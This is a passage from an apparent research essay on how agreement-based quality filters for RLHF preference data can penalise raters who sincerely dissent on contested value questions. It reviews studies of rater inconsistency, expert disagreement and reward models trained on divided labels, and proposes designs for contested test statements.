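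A reward model fitted to these weighted votes with the Bradley-Terry formula would put a gap of 2.94 between the two sides of the question, compared with 0.85 for the raw votes. If all the raters are 95% accurate, a seven-to-three vote gives odds of 19⁴, about 130,000 to one, that the majority is right. Lowering the B raters' accuracy to 0.59 raises the odds to about 300 million to one, for the same reason as in the five-rater example. Even the lower figure is inflated, because the calculation treats seven people with a shared outlook as if they judged independently.

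The B raters' score is 0.95 − 0.9f, where f is the share of contested statements in the set, so it depends heavily on which statements the developer included. The table shows how this affects a vote on a contested statement.

| Contested share of the statements used for scoring | B rater's score | B rater's log-odds weight | A's share of the weight, log-odds | A's share of the weight, proportional |
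|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 2.94 | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 85% | 74% |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 95% | 79% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 82% |
| 100% | 0.05 | −2.94 | B's votes count for A's line | 98% |

In the bottom row, the developer fitted the scores only on contested statements. A score of 0.05 gives a negative weight, which reverses the B raters' votes, as a low q does in Crowd-BT. The result is the same as if all ten raters had voted for A's line. A developer who wanted a hard test of a filter might collect only contested statements, and would then get this result even though the raters had done nothing wrong.

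These figures are approximate because they treat each group as voting in a block on contested statements, although each rater departs from the group's line 5% of the time. Including those departures doesn't change the pattern. The average raw split is then 68/32, which log-odds weights turn into about 90/10, and A's line lacks a majority on about 4% of contested statements, nearly always because of a five-five tie.

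On the contested statements, the score depends on whom the developer hired. If the developer had recruited three people from group A and seven from group B, the two groups would have swapped scores without anyone changing an answer.

### What the raters are there to do

Whether 0.59 is an unfair score depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles, called extension, evidence and authority, and agreement means something different in each.

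Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to look at. The correct answer is the one the designers would have given, and they can overrule any rater. Agreement between raters suggests that the raters have understood what the designers want, but the designers can check this directly by labelling some items themselves. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When choosing raters, they tended to turn away candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If designers who shared group A's position set that threshold, candidates from group B would fall below it once contested statements made up more than 22% of the trial. Under extension, excluding them is acceptable, because a B rater would be bad at predicting what these designers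 think. But the designers couldn't then describe the result as what people in general prefer.

When designers use ratings as evidence, Coyne distinguishes between learning whether a statement is true and learning what a community believes or prefers. In the first case, Condorcet's reasoning applies, and agreement is evidence of correctness to the extent that its conditions hold. In the second, there is no reason to expect raters to agree. If they split 70/30, that split is the finding, and a filter that turns it into 95/5 makes the estimate wrong by 25 percentage points.

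If the raters are treated as an authority, their votes decide the matter. They resemble a small legislature, with standing because they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to be bound by their decisions. A majority can settle what the system will do, but losing a vote doesn't show that the minority was mistaken. Removing the raters who lose would also make the sample less representative, and its representativeness was the reason to listen to it. Coyne notes that losers have more reason to accept majority rule when there are many votes on many issues and they can expect to win some. Group B lacks that reason because it loses nearly all of the 40 contested votes.

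Instructions rarely make clear which of these jobs the rater has. A developer could ask whether the statement about ageing parents fits company policy, whether most people would accept it, or whether a chatbot should be able to assert it. A thoughtful B rater might answer no, yes and yes. If the instruction only asks for the "better" response, raters will choose different questions to answer, and Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement in such projects is often low. Raters who read the instruction in the less common way then get lower agreement scores.

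Developers also mix the roles. The Anthropic team that collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgements in 2022 let crowdworkers interpret the terms for themselves. The team chose people for the quality and variety of their conversations and did not filter by agreement, though it banned a few who did very poor work. Coyne classes these judgements as evidence. Filtering such data by agreement afterwards applies a test that the team deliberately left out.

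Coyne advises matching the raters' role to the question. Raters should serve as evidence where an independent standard exists, as with the right dose of a medicine. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, the role of extension or authority can be appropriate, but the role of evidence is not. Someone who thinks there is a fact about what children owe their parents will object that this assumes there isn't one, and Coyne concedes that the choice depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. But even if there is such a fact, the raters still fall into camps, with shared sources and unknown competence, so Condorcet's theorem gives no support to the majority. Coyne's warning against using agreement as evidence on such statements therefore holds up fairly well without settling the metaethical question.

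### Endorsement and correction

Some alignment researchers think that human endorsement is part of what makes something a human value, not just evidence of it. On their view, if nobody would endorse an action, even with plenty of time, good information and no pressure, then the action can't be in line with human values, however well a machine argued for it.

This view is plausible, but it gives a majority less power than one might expect. It counts something as a human value if anyone would endorse it after careful thought. Group B endorses its line on 40 statements and sticks to it, so both groups' lines qualify. The view also concerns what people would accept under good conditions, and a paid rater's first reaction late in a long shift is weak evidence of that. Critics add that people's considered answers change with the order of the arguments they hear, or with what they read that week,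 so better conditions may not produce one stable answer.

*Learning values, or defining them?* argues that when developers build a method for learning human values, it is more useful to ask whether its output is an acceptable definition of those values than to ask, as developers tend to, how close it comes to a true answer. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true answer, and the advice is meant to hold even if moral realists are right that one exists. For a quality filter, this means treating the reference label as a choice. A developer who picks the majority answer has decided that, for this system, the view of most of these raters will count as correct. The filter's later agreement with the majority doesn't justify that decision, though there may be other good reasons for it.

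Abram Demski, an alignment theorist, has proposed an ideal he calls learning normativity, where normativity means correct behaviour, in the sense of what one should do. His main example is language. Nearly every child learns the difference between correct usage and a typo, even though people make slips when they speak, dictionaries contain errors, and every written rule of grammar has exceptions. What most speakers say is excellent evidence of correct usage, but the two can differ because some mistakes are common.

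Demski thinks a system that learns what people value should be in the same position as the child, able to correct itself at every level. It should treat any single piece of feedback as possibly wrong. It should be able to revise what it takes the feedback to mean, since "weird" can mean "bad" or merely "unusual". It should also be able to revise how it judges feedback, because the standard for telling good feedback from bad also came from fallible people.

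Most agreement-based scores fall short of this ideal because they never revise the assumption that one answer best explains all the votes. They update their estimates of each rater's reliability, and methods descended from Dawid and Skene's also update the label on each item. But a B rater who thinks voting is a bad way to settle a statement can only vote against the statement, with no way to register that objection.

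Demski has sketched a mechanism, which *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* describes along with two rival approaches. It uses quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the best few per cent of their options instead of always taking the very best, which limits the damage when the ranking is slightly wrong. In outline:

1. People propose several collections of systems that they consider safe, each with a rule for ranking its members.
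2. Each rule picks out the top few per cent of its collection.
3. A system drawn from one of these selections proposes a new collection, and a system drawn from another supplies the rule for ranking it.
4. The process repeats until a further round changes nothing, although anyone can still add another round if values change.

The essay describes this as the most promising of the three approaches, mainly because it includes a notion of improvement and always remains open to revision. It also calls the model sketchy and hard to implement. The proposal is therefore useful as a standard of comparison, but it gives developers no method they could apply to a preference dataset now.

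The essay's own argument that there is no ground truth is weaker. It is that any general value has exceptions. For example, leaving a party early is usually fine, but perhaps not when the party is for your sister's wedding. This shows that a short general rule won't be right everywhere, but there could still be a right answer about the sister's party, and the essay itself ends by calling some values "locally" correct.

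Exceptions do matter for contested statements. A rater who endorses the duty to parents may be picturing a frail, affectionate mother, while one who rejects it may be picturing a violent father. They might agree about both cases, but their votes would look like a conflict of values because the statement left out the detail their answers depended on.

### When a minority answer is surprisingly popular

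A better way of counting answers might find the cases in which the minority is right. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. They then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who know this also know that most people don't. Yes voters expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and no voters expect to be outnumbered, so both groups predict a large share of yes votes. The actual share is smaller, so "no" is chosen as the answer because it gets more votes than predicted.

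The theory behind this compares possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody is certain which world is real. If both worlds seem equally likely at first, a person inclined to say yes should treat that inclination as mild evidence for the 90% world. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives that world a 60% chance, so the person should predict 78% yes votes. A person inclined to say no should give it a 20% chance and predict 66%. In the real world, where 60% say yes, the average prediction is about 73%. The actual share is lower than predicted, so the method picks "no", even though most people would say yes in either world.

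Asking people how confident they are wouldn't replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no, on which ideal reasoners would give identical votes with identical confidence and differ only in their predictions of others' votes.

In practice, the method also made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting over 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge, where participants mostly predicted nearly even splits, which gave the method little information to use. In the art study, when a work was worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time, because each professional knew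 that expensive works are rare and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

This is good evidence for factual questions, and it should carry over to some value statements. People who know that antibiotics don't cure colds probably also know that many others believe they do. The method may also work for the landlord statement. Suppose 70% of raters endorse it and expect 95% to do the same, while the 30% who noticed the wheelchair ramp expect 85% of raters to miss it and endorse the statement. The average prediction is then 92%, well above the actual 70%, so the method selects the careful readers' answer.

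The same calculation goes wrong on contested statements. Suppose that 70% of raters accept the duty to parents. If this majority live mostly among people like themselves, they may expect 90% of raters to accept it, while the dissenters, who are used to being outnumbered, expect 60%. The average prediction is 81%, so rejecting the duty becomes the surprisingly popular answer. If the majority instead expect 70% and the dissenters expect 50%, the average is 64%, and the method selects acceptance. The raters hold the same views about parents in both cases, so the result depends on how well each group knows the other, which often favors a minority that is used to being outnumbered.

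McCoy and Prelec describe, for another purpose, an old experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half agreed, and they predicted that 61% of other students would. Those who refused predicted that 30% would. The average prediction was therefore about 45%, which is below the actual half, so agreeing was the surprisingly popular answer. But the question was about what each student was willing to do, and no answer was correct for all of them.

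The theory requires that each possible answer correspond to a possible state of the world, and that people share an understanding of how opinion would be distributed in each. This is easy to imagine for the Philadelphia question, but it is much less clear what the world would look like if adult children had no duty to their parents, or how many people would then say they had one. A moral realist could argue that more people would sense the duty if it were real, in which case the method might apply. Prelec and colleagues are fairly hopeful, and suggest using the method for artistic merit and legal disputes. But none of their 490 items tested such judgements, since the art study asked about market prices. According to *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, researchers have usually applied the method to factual judgements and have rarely tried it even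 on predictions of future events.

A developer also has to collect the predictions along with the answers, so the method can't be used on a dataset that lacks them. The method is harder to apply to rankings than to pairs, because four responses can be ordered in 24 ways and nobody can sensibly predict the share of votes for each. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) compares how hard people find different ways of asking for votes and predictions, and how well each way recovers the correct order.

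The predictions may be more useful for scoring raters than for choosing answers. *Whose data can we trust* uses them to identify credible survey respondents, with a score that measures how far a person's prediction was from the actual distribution of answers. A dissenter doesn't lose points for dissenting. When the true split is 70/30, a B rater who predicts 60/40 gets a penalty of 0.02, while a careless rater who enters 50/50 gets 0.08. This would separate the two kinds of rater who both scored 0.59 in the ten-rater example. But it would misjudge a sincere B rater who wrongly believes that most people share their view. If that rater predicts 30/70, the penalty is 0.34, four times the careless rater's.

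## What studies have found about contested items

The ten-rater example assumed that careful people stick to their position on a contested statement 95% of the time. Researchers have studied how consistently real raters hold their positions, why they disagree, and what models learn from divided feedback. Most of this work describes the feedback a filter would receive rather than testing a filter. Two studies partly test one. Ghafouri and colleagues dropped inconsistent raters and recorded how the majority verdict changed, and Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on data with different levels of agreement.

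### How steady raters are

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently people graded prompts with similar meanings in PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people graded how harmful various prompts were. They called a pair of similar prompts inconsistent if the same rater's two grades were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale that both datasets use. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.91%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.66%).

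These figures are a poor measure of how often raters contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses as well as matching prompts, and a rater can reasonably give different grades to two different answers. A check of a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs gave a rate of 54.94%, so the result depends heavily on the choice of pairs.

The PluriHarms figure has a different problem, because it counts some ratings as inconsistent even though they match what the researchers expected. All 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt deserved a higher harm grade. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases are ones where the rater scored that prompt more than 15 points above the other. (The main text defines the categories differently, but only the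 appendix's definitions match the totals.) If those cases are not counted as inconsistent, the rate falls from 36% to about 20%.

The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which someone graded the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with grades 15 to 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by probable cause:

- They put 25 cases (57%) down to non-attitudes. One rater gave an accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache 89 on one occasion and 15 on another.
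- They classed 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, judgements that people assemble on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.
- They classed four (9%) as measurement artifacts, where the rater seems to have misread the task. One rater gave 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt.
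- The last case was the grade for agreeing that insurrection leaders can't be good people, which they took for a real view that hadn't settled.

Most of the 44 cases therefore concern content that doesn't involve anyone's values, and a filter that drops such answers does little harm. Only four involved value-laden content, far too few to support a conclusion about value statements. The sorting was also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude partly because they could see no plausible basis for a preference, which helps explain why every inconsistent grade for a greeting or a thank-you ended up in that category. Because they examined only inconsistent grades, the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

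Three of the seven pairs from PluriHarms contained what Ghafouri and colleagues considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, the rater's two harm grades were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a grade of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

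The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, though. Raters gave the first an average of 79.6 and the second 64.7, so many of them apparently saw a difference. Without that pair, the rate is 13%. A pair about reverse-engineering software is better evidence, because the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22% of raters graded the two prompts more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Nobody in PluriHarms graded an identical prompt twice, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from wording and how much from raters' ordinary inconsistency.

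Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated identical questions. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six scenarios came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled and the patients sometimes swapping sides. The analysis covers 404 people who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

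On average, participants gave an answer different from their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when nearly all the details favoured one patient. The 95% in the ten-rater example is therefore about right for easy moral choices but too high for hard ones.

People who considered more factors changed their answers more often, as did people who took longer to decide, though to a lesser extent. Filters that score raters on self-consistency may therefore penalise people for weighing more considerations on hard questions. Carelessness probably caused some of the changes too. The least steady group in the study, whose answers and general way of deciding both kept changing, answered faster than a group whose answers changed but whose way of deciding didn't.

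That least steady group contained 153 of the 404 participants. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices, the models' error rates were 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one. They didn't test a filter, but one that dropped this group would make the remaining choices easier to predict and would exclude 38% of the participants.

Whether that would be an improvement depends on why their answers changed, and Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone don't reveal this. Some participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. The study also used hypothetical cases and lay people, and it lasted only days, so it provides little evidence about how moral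 views change over years.

### What removing inconsistent raters changes

When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped raters, they used a different measure of inconsistency from the one above. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's grades within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the same rater's grades

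The ratio is well below 1 when the rater gives similar grades to prompts on the same theme, and near 1 when the rater's grades vary as much within the theme as across the whole dataset.

Raters with below-median ratios graded harm 13.19 points higher on average than the other raters did. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if the majority graded it above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of the raters, rather than from all of them, reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11.

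Their main result is that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but they don't explain how this follows from the counts. Seventeen flips would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and 28 flips, the two counts together, would be 18.6% of about 150. They also say the filtering shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points, but 13.19 is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

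Even with these corrections, this is good evidence that the choice of raters affects which prompts count as harmful. It doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, because PluriHarms has no independent record of which prompts are really harmful. The gap between the two halves has at least two plausible explanations, with opposite implications for the filter.

One possible explanation is that the less consistent raters paid less attention. Careless grades tend to fall near the middle of the scale, which lowers the average for dangerous prompts. If so, removing these raters brings the average closer to what attentive people think.

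The other possible explanation is that the less consistent raters drew finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues expected a thoughtful person to see more harm in asking what personal details a school keeps on its pupils than in asking how it records their grades. Someone who scores those two prompts far apart has more variance on the theme, and so looks less consistent than someone who scores both 80. If this explains the difference between the two halves, the filter removes the people who read most closely and keeps those who rate everything on an alarming subject as harmful.

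Removing half the raters at random would also flip some verdicts, since a small change can alter the verdict on a prompt whose grades are close to 50. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with random removal, so it is unclear how many of the flips are due to choosing raters by consistency.

Raters' inconsistency ratios varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad raters, so any cut-off is a matter of judgement. Age, politics, religion and other traits explained almost none of the variation. This suggests that the filter wouldn't mainly remove people from one demographic group, although an analysis of 97 raters could easily miss a small effect. But the filter mostly removed lenient raters, who may share an outlook even if they don't share a demographic.

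Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge it's still an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model. They also point out that consistency checks miss differences in how raters read the question. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass every check, and their disagreement will look like a conflict of preferences.

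### When the raters are experts

Developers might hire specialists to avoid these problems. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists graded 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute group practice session, they used eight five-point scales for qualities such as empathy, correctness and potential harm.

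The raters agreed poorly on all eight scales. The study's main measure, the intraclass correlation (ICC), is the share of the variation in grades that reflects real differences between the responses rather than differences between raters or random error. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor.

The lowest figure was for boundaries and disclaimers, the scale for how clearly a chatbot explains its limits. A second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203 on that scale. Zero is the level expected by chance, so the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. One of them, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

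In an interview, Expert C said that to earn a high grade, a response had to remind the user explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, which few responses did. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards seem defensible, and practice on the scales would not have reconciled them unless one of the experts changed theirs.

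C's long run of 2s looks the same as that of a rater pressing one button to finish sooner. Both raters would get low agreement-based scores and top self-consistency scores. C's reason for the 2s emerged only in an interview. However, C's grades on the harm scales averaged above 4.7, so a filter that used all eight scales might not have excluded C.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that C had a single coherent outlook, but part of their evidence is doubtful. They take C's high grades on the harm scales to mean that C saw more danger than the others did. But they also say that 5 is the best grade on every scale, which would mean that C saw the least danger. The interviews still support their account of the disagreement about boundaries.

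The researchers also emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most on the most dangerous topics. Their grades deviated by an average of 0.598 of a point on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on those about self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point, and the average deviation was slightly higher still for responses about hallucinations (0.602).

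Jafari and colleagues studied only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so their results can't show how common such disagreement is among experts. Each psychiatrist graded each response only once, so the results also can't show how consistent each one was. The study didn't test a filter. The low ICC figures may overstate the problem for pairwise comparisons. If C and A had compared responses two at a time, the constant gap between their grades would have disappeared, and C would probably have called most pairs a tie on boundaries. But the study does show that qualified raters with shared instructions can disagree.

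### What models learn from divided feedback

Values are only one reason raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets that RGPO's developers also used. It counted a pair as divided if raters preferred opposite responses and at least one did so strongly. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

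They then coded a sample of divided pairs by hand for the causes of disagreement, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting, literary taste and unclear requests were also common. In 14% and 24% of cases, respectively, a response contained errors, which some raters may have caught and others missed. A quality score should favour raters who catch such errors.

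Contested values appeared mostly in disagreements about refusals. For example, one MultiPref prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said there are none, and the other listed some. Safety disagreements of this kind made up 16% of the MultiPref sample but didn't occur in the HelpSteer2 sample. These percentages are rough because the coders inferred the causes of disagreement from the text without asking the raters, and agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the results suggest that a developer who wants to study contested values can't just take the divided pairs from an ordinary dataset, because most of those pairs are about style.

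Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, first on the majority label for each pair and then on every rater's label. The table shows the models' average predicted probability that a rater would prefer the response the model scored higher, for pairs not used in training.

| How raters judged the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
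|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Preferences diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models were less confident about ties, as they should be, but about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. Some groups contain only about 70 pairs, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the models clearly didn't treat the two options in a divided pair as nearly equal.

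On MultiPref, a reward model trained on majority votes assigns a probability of about 20% to a vote against the response it scores higher, whether the raters were divided or agreed. A filter that relies on this probability can't distinguish one rater's mistake from the vote of a large minority. When Zhang and colleagues used the gap between the two responses' scores to identify divided pairs, the models did slightly worse than guessing. They then trained models to predict a spread of opinion for each response, and these did better than guessing, though far from perfectly.

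Keeping all the labels made the models less confident about everything and barely helped them separate divided pairs from agreed ones. The earlier calculation, in which a 60/40 split produced a 60% prediction, holds for a pair considered by itself. But a real reward model has to generalise from thousands of pairs to new ones, and it may never learn which kinds of response divide people. A developer can therefore keep every dissenting judgement and still end up with a reward model that clearly favours one response when people are divided.

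Like *Omni-Reward*, the original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to obtain the individual labels to study them.

Other kinds of models also do worse on disputed items. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained BERT, a small language model, on HateXplain, a dataset of posts that raters labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. The boundary between hateful and offensive accounted for 42.6% of the disagreement, which is consistent with raters setting different thresholds for hate. The classifier was right about 80% of the time on posts where raters agreed and about 58% on posts where they disagreed.

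A version that learned from the raters' split instead of the majority label had the same 22-point drop, and one that modelled each rater separately had a 28-point drop. Three further attempts to fix the problem after labelling also failed, and Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the solution has to come from how annotation is designed. They tested ways of using divided labels and reported no results for a filter that removes them.

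If "right" means matching the majority label, part of the drop from 80% to 58% is unavoidable. When three raters split two to one, one of them fails to match the majority, so the raters' own average accuracy on such posts is only 67%. A classifier at 58% is 9 points below that average, a much smaller gap than the 22-point drop from 80%.

Language-model judges have a similar weakness. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had two versions of Google's Gemma 4 model choose the better argument in 15,000 pairs. The argument that crowdworkers had scored higher counted as the correct choice. Each model judged each pair twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, and the accuracy figures cover only the pairs where it chose the same argument both times.

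When the crowd's scores were close, the smaller model picked the winner 55.0% of the time and the larger one 57.1%, barely better than chance. When the scores were furthest apart, they picked it 93.3% and 95.0% of the time. The larger model's verdicts are therefore reliable mainly on the clear pairs, where a developer needs them least. If a developer used it to remove every human label it contradicted, then among the pairs it decided, it would reject the crowd's choice on about 5% of the clearest pairs and 43% of the close ones.

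The close pairs aren't necessarily contested, since two arguments that everyone finds equally good also get similar scores. When scores are nearly equal, which argument ranks higher is close to arbitrary, so a model that picks the other one hasn't clearly made a mistake. The result is therefore weaker evidence against model judges than it first appears, but it does show that a judge's performance on easy pairs doesn't predict its behaviour on close ones.

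Swapping the order of the arguments does little to reveal the problem. The larger model reversed its choice on only 16.6% of the close pairs. On most of the rest, it gave the same answer both times, and that answer matched the crowd's only slightly more often than chance.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found the same gap between consistency and correctness when they trained the smaller model on moral dilemmas, using its own judgements of its arguments as the reward. On ambiguous moral questions, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model became more likely to accept a user's framing of a situation, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Although these results come from a model rather than human raters, they are a reason for caution about judging a filter by how consistent the remaining feedback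 is.

### Training with and without divided items

Gooding and Mansoor's experiment comes closest to showing what happens to a reward model when a developer selects data by agreement between judges. They used a large collection of human choices between two summaries of the same online post, keeping only the pairs that more than one person had judged. They made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from these pairs. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one reproduced the range of agreement in the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other comparisons.

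The set with a range of agreement produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced by far the least accurate. The low-agreement set did poorly because some of its pairs had split the raters 11 to 11, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn about which summary is better. More surprisingly, the mixed set beat the high-agreement set. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people tend to agree when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such pairs learns superficial differences, and adding harder pairs helps it learn finer ones.

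The training set also affected what the models rewarded. Gooding and Mansoor compared each model's scores with experts' grades of other summaries for coherence, factual consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The table gives the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means the model and the experts ranked the summaries in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
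|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on the highest-agreement pairs was much better at rewarding factual consistency, while the one trained on the full range was better at rewarding coherence and relevance. Dropping contested items may therefore change which qualities a reward model rewards, as well as its accuracy. Dropping these items might even be the right choice if factual errors matter most.

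This is reasonable evidence against keeping only the items on which raters agree. It is in some tension with the PrefCleanBench results, where removing labels that most of a committee of reward models rejected usually helped. However, that filter doesn't depend on whether human raters agree.

The experiment's test comparisons were a random sample with a range of agreement, which favoured the model trained on the similarly mixed set. All four training sets were the same size, whereas a real filter leaves the developer with less data.

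The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to values. Raters can split over two summaries because the summaries are almost equally good, and a model can learn from how small the difference is. But when raters disagree about two statements on what children owe their parents, each rater may think one statement is far better than the other, and training on their votes could have a quite different effect.

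## Writing contested and adversarial test statements

Votes alone rarely show why raters disagree. To test how a filter treats sincere dissent, a developer therefore needs statements designed to cause disagreement about an issue chosen in advance. The steps are to write several kinds of statements, try them on people, and then add some feedback of known origin. Researchers have used most of these steps separately, but there seems to be no published trial of them all together, so the example statements and cut-offs below are proposals.

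### Five kinds of statement

Each test statement should have a property that its writer built in deliberately and that a good quality score would reflect. The table gives an example of each of five kinds of statement, all based on the question of whether a doctor should tell a patient the full truth about a terminal diagnosis.

| Kind | Test statement | Uncontested twin | What the writer knows by design |
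|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere value conflict | "A doctor should tell a terminally ill patient the full truth, even if the family asks the doctor not to." | "A doctor should treat a terminally ill patient's pain, even if the family has been rude to the doctor." | Attentive raters on both sides deserve equal treatment. |
| Popular error | "A doctor should not mention hospice to a patient with four months to live, because hospices only take people in their last days." | "A doctor should mention hospice to a patient with four weeks to live, because hospices care for people who are dying." | The premise is false, so raters who reject the statement for that reason are right. |
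| Paired wordings | The truth-telling statement, about a patient with "a 10% chance of surviving the year" or "a 90% chance of dying within the year". | The statement about pain, with the same two phrases. | The same answer should get the same score under either wording. |
| Vague agreement | "A doctor should be honest with a terminally ill patient." | "A doctor should wash their hands before examining a terminally ill patient." | Endorsement doesn't show that raters agree about particular cases. |
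| Nothing to judge | "A doctor should greet a terminally ill patient with 'Good morning' instead of 'Hello'." | "A doctor should greet a terminally ill patient with 'Good morning' instead of an insult." | No answer is better than another, so nobody should lose credit for theirs. |

The twin is a statement of similar length and topic that nearly everyone judges alike. A filter might handle the truth-telling statement badly because it works poorly on medical topics or long sentences. If the filter drops just as much feedback on the twin about pain, disagreement over the truth-telling statement isn't the cause.

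People on both sides of the truth-telling statement can have good reasons. One rater may think patients need to know so that they can settle their affairs, while another thinks the family can best tell how much the patient can bear. Among attentive raters, the filter should keep both sides' feedback at the same rate, but the overall rates can differ. Suppose 70 raters accept the statement and 30 reject it, and five on each side clicked at random. A perfect filter would keep 65 of the 70 (93%) and 25 of the 30 (83%). Random clicks make up a larger share of the smaller group, so a small gap in these rates doesn't prove that a filter is biased against dissent.

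Huang and colleagues write that the "true preference" in their RGPO model is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer." A test statement that sincerely divides people over values would check this. If attentive members of the smaller camp get lower reliability scores than attentive members of the larger one, the model is in practice treating the larger camp's answer as correct.

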